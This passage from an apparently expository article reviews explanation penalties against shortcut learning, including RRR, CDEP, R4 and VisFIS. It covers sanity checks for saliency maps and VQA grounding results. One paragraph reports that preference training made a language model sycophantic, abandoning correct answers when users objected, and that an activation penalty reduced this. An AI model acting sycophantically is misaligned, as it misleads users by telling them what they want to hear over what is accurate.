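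A test with arbitrary masks revealed a more serious problem for CDEP. Friedrich and colleagues marked a small rectangle that touched neither the digit nor the patch. A penalty there should make little difference, because the mask contains no useful information. With correct masks on Decoy MNIST, CDEP gained 18.2 percentage points over ordinary training and RRR gained 19.9. With arbitrary masks, RRR gained only 3.3, but CDEP still gained 17.8. Most of CDEP's improvement on this task therefore can't come from what the person marked, and Friedrich and colleagues concluded that it fails a basic sanity check. They did not repeat the ColorMNIST experiment, so the test doesn't challenge CDEP's best result.

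Friedrich and colleagues also introduced a "wrong reason" score, which measures how much of the marked area an explanation highlights:

$$\mathrm{WR}=\frac{\sum_d b_\alpha(E_d)\,A_d}{\sum_d A_d}$$

$E_d$ is the saliency of pixel $d$, with negative values set to zero and the rest rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The function $b_\alpha$ turns it into 1 if it exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ (which can be the average saliency over the test set) and 0 otherwise. $A$ is the annotation mask. A score of 100% means that the explanation highlights the whole shortcut. They computed it with three kinds of explanation on Decoy MNIST:

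| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| RRR | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| CDEP | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |

RRR looks perfect under the explanation it penalizes but much less so under the others, which Friedrich and colleagues call overfitting to the explainer. But the RRR network was exactly as accurate as one that had never seen a patch, so it can hardly have relied much on patches. The 32.1% probably reflects LIME more than the network. On skin images, RRR halved the score under input gradients, from 33.2% to 16.6%, but barely changed it under LIME (63.6% to 58.9%). Accuracy did not improve either, so it is unclear whether RRR changed which features the network relied on there.

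### Newer penalties against shortcuts

According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), Robert Geirhos and colleagues named the wider problem "shortcut learning" in 2020, the year CDEP appeared. Research under this name covers far more than explanations. Some methods label the training examples that go against the shortcut, and others add examples without it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists explanation penalties as one way to change the training itself, along with using a model trained on balanced data to teach another model.

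Some recent work keeps the input gradient and tries to make it more reliable. Ghitu and colleagues argue that RRR can make the gradient small at a training example while it remains large close by. Their method, R4, penalizes the largest gradient in a neighborhood:

$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\left\lVert A\odot\nabla_x f(x+A\odot\xi)\right\rVert$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the change $\xi$ affects only the masked features. Finding the true maximum is intractable, so R4 has three versions, each using a different approximation. On Decoy MNIST, the best version reached 94.7% accuracy on the worst-performing group, compared with 85.4% for RRR. On skin images, worst-group accuracy was 51.7% with ordinary training, 63.0% with RRR and 78.2% with the best version of R4. However, RRR lowered average accuracy on the skin images from 82.0% to 72.5%, which fits the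 trouble Rieger and colleagues had with it.

In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) consider input gradients unstable and often unfaithful in vision transformers, which are image networks built on attention. They instead use a saliency method designed for transformers, and they have other AI models draw the masks, which mark meaningful parts such as a bird's beak and wings. Fine-tuning on only 1,500 images improved accuracy on five sets of unusual images, such as sketches and objects seen from odd angles. They also needed a term that kept the model close to its original predictions. Without it, the saliency maps closely resembled the masks, but accuracy fell severely.

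Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found much smaller benefits from explanation penalties. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts that predicted the label: a colored square, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then trained a standard image network and a pretrained vision transformer with penalties on input gradients. The penalties moved up to 14 percentage points more of the saliency onto the clothing, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Training on copies of the images with the background removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it was least effective against the tint, which also covers the clothing. The result favors changing the data, as CAIPI does, at least when a mask can separate the shortcut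 from the object.

Other researchers have moved the penalty inside the network. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) introduced a method that finds a direction in a layer's activations corresponding to an unwanted concept, and penalizes the gradient along it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, extend this approach to larger models. The simplest version of their penalty is

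$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle^2\right]$$

where $z$ is the layer's activations, $s$ is the output score and $v$ is the direction of the concept. This is almost RRR's penalty, with a concept in place of the masked pixels. To find $v$, they subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it.

They tested it on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so the bird and the background predict the label equally well. They found the background's direction, $v$, from 64 birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds. The worst-group accuracy of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties. When they kept $v$ fixed, the network came to encode the background in a new direction that the penalty did not cover, so they recomputed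 $v$ every 100 training steps.

Fel and colleagues tried several penalties besides the plain gradient. With the pretrained layers frozen, the choice of penalty made little difference, but the choice of direction mattered a lot. Using the difference of averages as the direction gave about 90% accuracy on the worst group, while a direction from a classifier trained to detect the background gave about 80%. This suggests that RRR's weakness lies less in penalizing gradients than in applying the penalty to pixels, which is close to what Ross concluded in his thesis.

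The same approach can work when nobody has specified the shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a drain in a chest X-ray often indicates the disease. Fel and colleagues had a language model pick out a network's internal features that looked irrelevant to the disease. Ordinary training scored 33.3% on the worst group, and training on balanced data scored 56.0%. Several of the penalties matched or exceeded the balanced result without using drain labels to find the directions. However, each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes the score by four points.

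They also applied the penalty to language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Training on pairs of better and worse answers had made a 7-billion-parameter model more sycophantic: it more often gave up its answer when a user objected. Penalizing the product of the gradient and the activation kept sycophancy near its level before this training and preserved almost all the gains on other benchmarks, though several other penalties failed. Filtering the training data had barely helped, since a language model that judged the answers found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the pairs. An annotation mask would have been little use because there were hardly any words to mark.

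## The view that saliency maps are a poor training target

CDEP replaces one explanation with another, but other researchers doubt that any saliency map is a good training target. A saliency map summarizes what a network does, and training reduces a penalty on that summary in whatever way is easiest. The network can therefore produce a better map while still using the shortcut. Its accuracy can also improve for reasons unrelated to the map.

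### Whether the map reflects the model

An explanation penalty is pointless if the map doesn't depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests of whether it does. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

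Plain input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop also computes gradients, but it discards the negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized, and they still highlighted most of the digit in a network trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backprop's maps by Grad-CAM's. The maps from both failing methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that doesn't use a neural network.

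These results do not refute RRR, which penalizes plain gradients. Adebayo and colleagues tested the gradient of a single class score, while RRR uses the summed log probabilities, but the two are closely related. If $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ before the network converts it into the probability $\hat{y}_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_k\log\hat{y}_k=\sum_k(1-K\hat{y}_k)\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

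RRR's gradient is thus a weighted sum of the gradients that passed, and there is no obvious reason why it would do worse.

Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, however. A method that used the weights as the seed for a random pattern would pass, and its maps would be useless. The tests also show that a map's appearance can be misleading. Integrated gradients, a relative of expected gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. Some of the evidence for explanation penalties relies on how maps look, including Schramowski and colleagues' result on the horse pictures.

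Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the weight test's results depend on the task. An MNIST image contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of the digit, even if the saliency method is sound. They built tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label was always the object from a particular group, in this case the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs when the network was random but only the espresso after training.

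Guided Backprop therefore does depend on the network, at least on some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld did not repeat the test with shuffled labels, so their result does not affect Guided Backprop's failure on that test. They concluded that the weight test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. If so, RRR gets only weak support from plain gradients passing it.

### Small gradients on features that matter

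A gradient can be an accurate description of the network at one point and still be misleading about the feature. Suppose a network has two classes, and the difference between their scores is

$$f(x)=\tanh(20(x-0.5))$$

where $x$ is 1 if a photograph contains a colored patch and 0 if it doesn't. The output goes from −1 without the patch to 1 with it, so the patch decides the prediction. But the slope is only about $1.6\times10^{-7}$ at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, because the whole change happens around $x=0.5$, where the slope is 20. Even with $\lambda_1=1000$, RRR's penalty on a photograph with the patch is about $6\times10^{-12}$. Using log probabilities doesn't help, since the score itself is flat.

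Large networks have such flat stretches too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes an experiment that scaled the brightness of an image's pixels from zero up to their real values and ran the resulting images through Inception, an accurate image network. The output leveled off before the pixels reached their real values, so the gradient at the real image could be tiny for features that mattered.

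In his thesis, Ross granted that input gradients can be tiny far from the decision boundary, but argued that they are still "exactly what is required for constraining the decision boundary". His argument holds if some training examples lie close to the boundary. In the example above, a photograph at $x=0.52$ would add about 10 to the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda_1$. But a patch is either present or absent, so no such photograph exists. RRR probably still works on Decoy MNIST because networks start training with gentler slopes, and the penalty acts on those slopes before flat stretches can form.

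Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem on RRR itself in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They trained a small network on points in a plane and penalized its gradient along the vertical axis. The decision boundary became vertical near every training point, as the penalty required, but curved in between, so the prediction still depended on vertical position. The boundary straightened only when they added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes the whole function smoother. They also proved a version of this for Gaussian processes, a family of models whose smoothness is an explicit parameter. Setting the gradient to zero at the training points limits the effect of an irrelevant feature only if the function is very smooth, and a very smooth function may fit the data poorly.

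Their remedy is to change the masked features during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\leq\kappa}\ell(f(x+\epsilon\odot A),y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $A$ is the annotation mask, $\epsilon$ is a change of at most $\kappa$ to each masked feature, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so one version searches for it with a method from research on adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images.

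| Training | Decoy MNIST variant | Sugar beet leaves | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| RRR | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

In this variant of Decoy MNIST, the decoy fills half the image. RRR made the gradient on the decoy very small, but it did so partly by making the network less sensitive to everything, so the gradient on the digit shrank too. The decoy's gradient was still about a quarter the size of the digit's. With another version of the remedy, which computes guaranteed bounds on the effect of any change, it was a twentieth.

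Training on changed inputs has the opposite weakness: it becomes less effective as the number of masked features grows. Heo and colleagues showed this for a linear model trained with random changes to its inputs, using data where $D$ irrelevant features each equal the label and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. The relevant feature gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, the weight is one half for 10 irrelevant features and one hundredth for 990. This may be why the combination did so well on the decoy images, where half the pixels are irrelevant. The objection therefore applies to using RRR's penalty alone, but the penalty is still useful alongside a method that covers the space between training points.

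Adebayo and colleagues also cite work by Amirata Ghorbani, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and others in which attacks manipulated saliency maps.

### Better accuracy without better maps

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues expected that teaching a network to use the right part of an image would improve both its saliency maps and its accuracy on new data. They first confirmed this on synthetic images, where the network had to tell one cross from two. A box in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct answer in training but the wrong one in testing. Methods that improved the maps also improved accuracy, although RRR trained unstably and never reached the best scores.

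They then built two tasks from real chest X-rays. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital dataset and 10% from another, and in testing the proportions were reversed. The mask covered the edges of the image, where the two sources visibly differed. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with the direction of the X-ray as the shortcut. For this task, the mask covered everything outside the boxes where experts had marked signs of the disease.

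The team compared RRR with four other methods, using an 18-layer network and ten training runs per method. GradMask penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff makes the network's internal activations similar for the original image and a copy with the masked pixels shuffled. The adversarial method has the same goal but trains a second network to tell the two apart. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled copies. To score each map, the team took its highest-valued pixels, as many as the relevant region contains, and divided their overlap with the region by the total area the two cover, so a perfect map scores 1.

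| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

An AUC below 0.5 is possible because the shortcut predicts the wrong label in the test images. The best-performing network on each task had slightly worse maps than the ordinary network. GradMask produced the best maps for pneumonia, but its predictions were no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues found no reliable relationship between map quality and accuracy in the X-rays, and came to doubt that saliency maps can reveal whether a network has learned a shortcut.

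In Viviano and colleagues' experiments, RRR improved neither the maps nor the accuracy. The penalty may have been too weak, since they searched for $\lambda_1$ only between 0.0001 and 10. That is far below the value Ross and colleagues usually used, though the values are not directly comparable.

Another possible explanation is that the shortcut has no specific location. Changing the hospital or the direction an X-ray is taken from changes the whole image, including the part the mask leaves alone, so a network can look at the lungs and still pick up the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues suggest this, and it fits their results on synthetic images, where the shortcut had its own location and the maps and accuracy improved together. If so, the problem is using masks against a shortcut that isn't in one place. Viviano and colleagues also note that their samples were small and that the training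 and test data differed greatly.

### Random cues in visual question answering

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether the content of human annotations matters. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a written question about an image. Models often ignore the image and give the usual answer to that type of question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this because the usual answers differ between the training and test sets.

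Shrestha and colleagues tested HINT and SCR, two methods related to RRR. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer is to each region of the image. HINT trains the model to rank the regions as people do, and SCR penalizes the model when an unimportant region influences the right answer more than an important one. Unlike RRR, both methods therefore reward sensitivity to relevant features.

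HINT raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% with human annotations, but it also reached 48.0% with annotations that pointed to irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random ones. SCR scored 49.1% with human annotations and 49.1% to 49.2% with irrelevant or random ones. On about 90% of questions, the versions of HINT trained with wrong annotations and the version trained with human ones were either both right or both wrong.

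Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by weakening the model's reliance on the usual answers. HINT lowered accuracy on the training set from 84.0% to 73.9%. On VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in the training and test data, it lowered accuracy on new questions from 64.4% to 61.3%. They also replaced the annotations with a crude penalty that pushes the scores of all answers toward zero. With this penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

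This is strong evidence that HINT's and SCR's gains on VQA-CPv2 did not come from the annotations. It also shows why a test with meaningless annotations, like the one CDEP failed, should be routine.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) replied with *VisFIS*, a method that passes such a test. It trains the model to answer correctly when it sees only the important regions, and to be uncertain when it sees only the unimportant ones. It also penalizes gradients on unimportant regions, much as RRR does, and rewards gradients that match the human annotations. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact annotations, VisFIS raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% on test questions whose usual answers had changed. With random annotations, accuracy fell to 33.3%. VisFIS also helped on two datasets of real photographs, where the gains also disappeared with random annotations.

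The results are less favorable to RRR's penalty on its own. The similar term in VisFIS reached 38.9% by itself, slightly less than the 39.1% reached by hiding random regions during training, a method that needs no annotations. But when Ying and colleagues compared explanation methods for use in VisFIS, plain input gradients worked best, ahead of expected gradients and several methods that perturb the input.

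Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that flawed data had hidden the benefit of these methods. Many VQA models receive a list of detected objects in place of the image, and the detector often misses or mislabels what the question is about. Training a model to rely on an object can't help if that object is missing from the list. In GQA, a large set of questions about photographs, only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them.

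Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training data and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything. On questions where the usual answers had changed, VisFIS raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%, compared with a gain of less than one point under standard conditions. HINT and SCR, which had slightly lowered accuracy before, raised it by just under two points. VisFIS gained less, reaching 66.4%, when the annotations matched objects only by location, not content, which suggests that accurate annotations matter. On VQA-HAT, a dataset with less precise annotations and more open-ended questions, the corrections brought no consistent benefit.

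The tests may also be unsuitable. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) examined four datasets meant to penalize models for ignoring the image. On one version of GQA, a standard model answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but for two-thirds of those answers it had not properly relied on the relevant objects. If a model can pass without using the right evidence, teaching it to use that evidence may not raise its score, and a higher score is weak evidence that the model's reasons have improved.

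### Whether supervision only makes explanations plausible

An explanation is plausible if it matches what a person would point to, whether or not it is faithful. Ying and colleagues looked at how the two properties relate to accuracy in 4 million predictions on CLEVR-XAI. Among the most faithful explanations, the most plausible accompanied a correct answer about 90% of the time and the least plausible about 12.5%. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it suggests that making a map more plausible is worthwhile only if the map is already faithful. VisFIS produced less plausible explanations on average than ordinary training but was more accurate.

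Ying and colleagues also tried to predict a model's accuracy on changed data. Accuracy on ordinary test data correlated with it at 0.86, and adding three measures of whether the model used the right regions did not improve the prediction. Such measures therefore cannot replace testing a model on data without the shortcut.

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, found that supervision can make explanations more plausible without making a model more accurate. They trained text classifiers to put more attention, the weight a model gives each word, on words that people had highlighted. The attention became more plausible on all three datasets. Accuracy, measured by F-score, stayed about the same for hate speech and restaurant reviews but fell on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.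 Nguyen and colleagues blame the fall on the annotation instructions, which led annotators to leave out words that the two sentences shared.

The goal of that study was plausible explanations, and it did not test the classifiers on data where a shortcut no longer worked. Dembinsky and colleagues ran such a test on images in 2026, and the penalties still changed the saliency maps far more than they improved accuracy.
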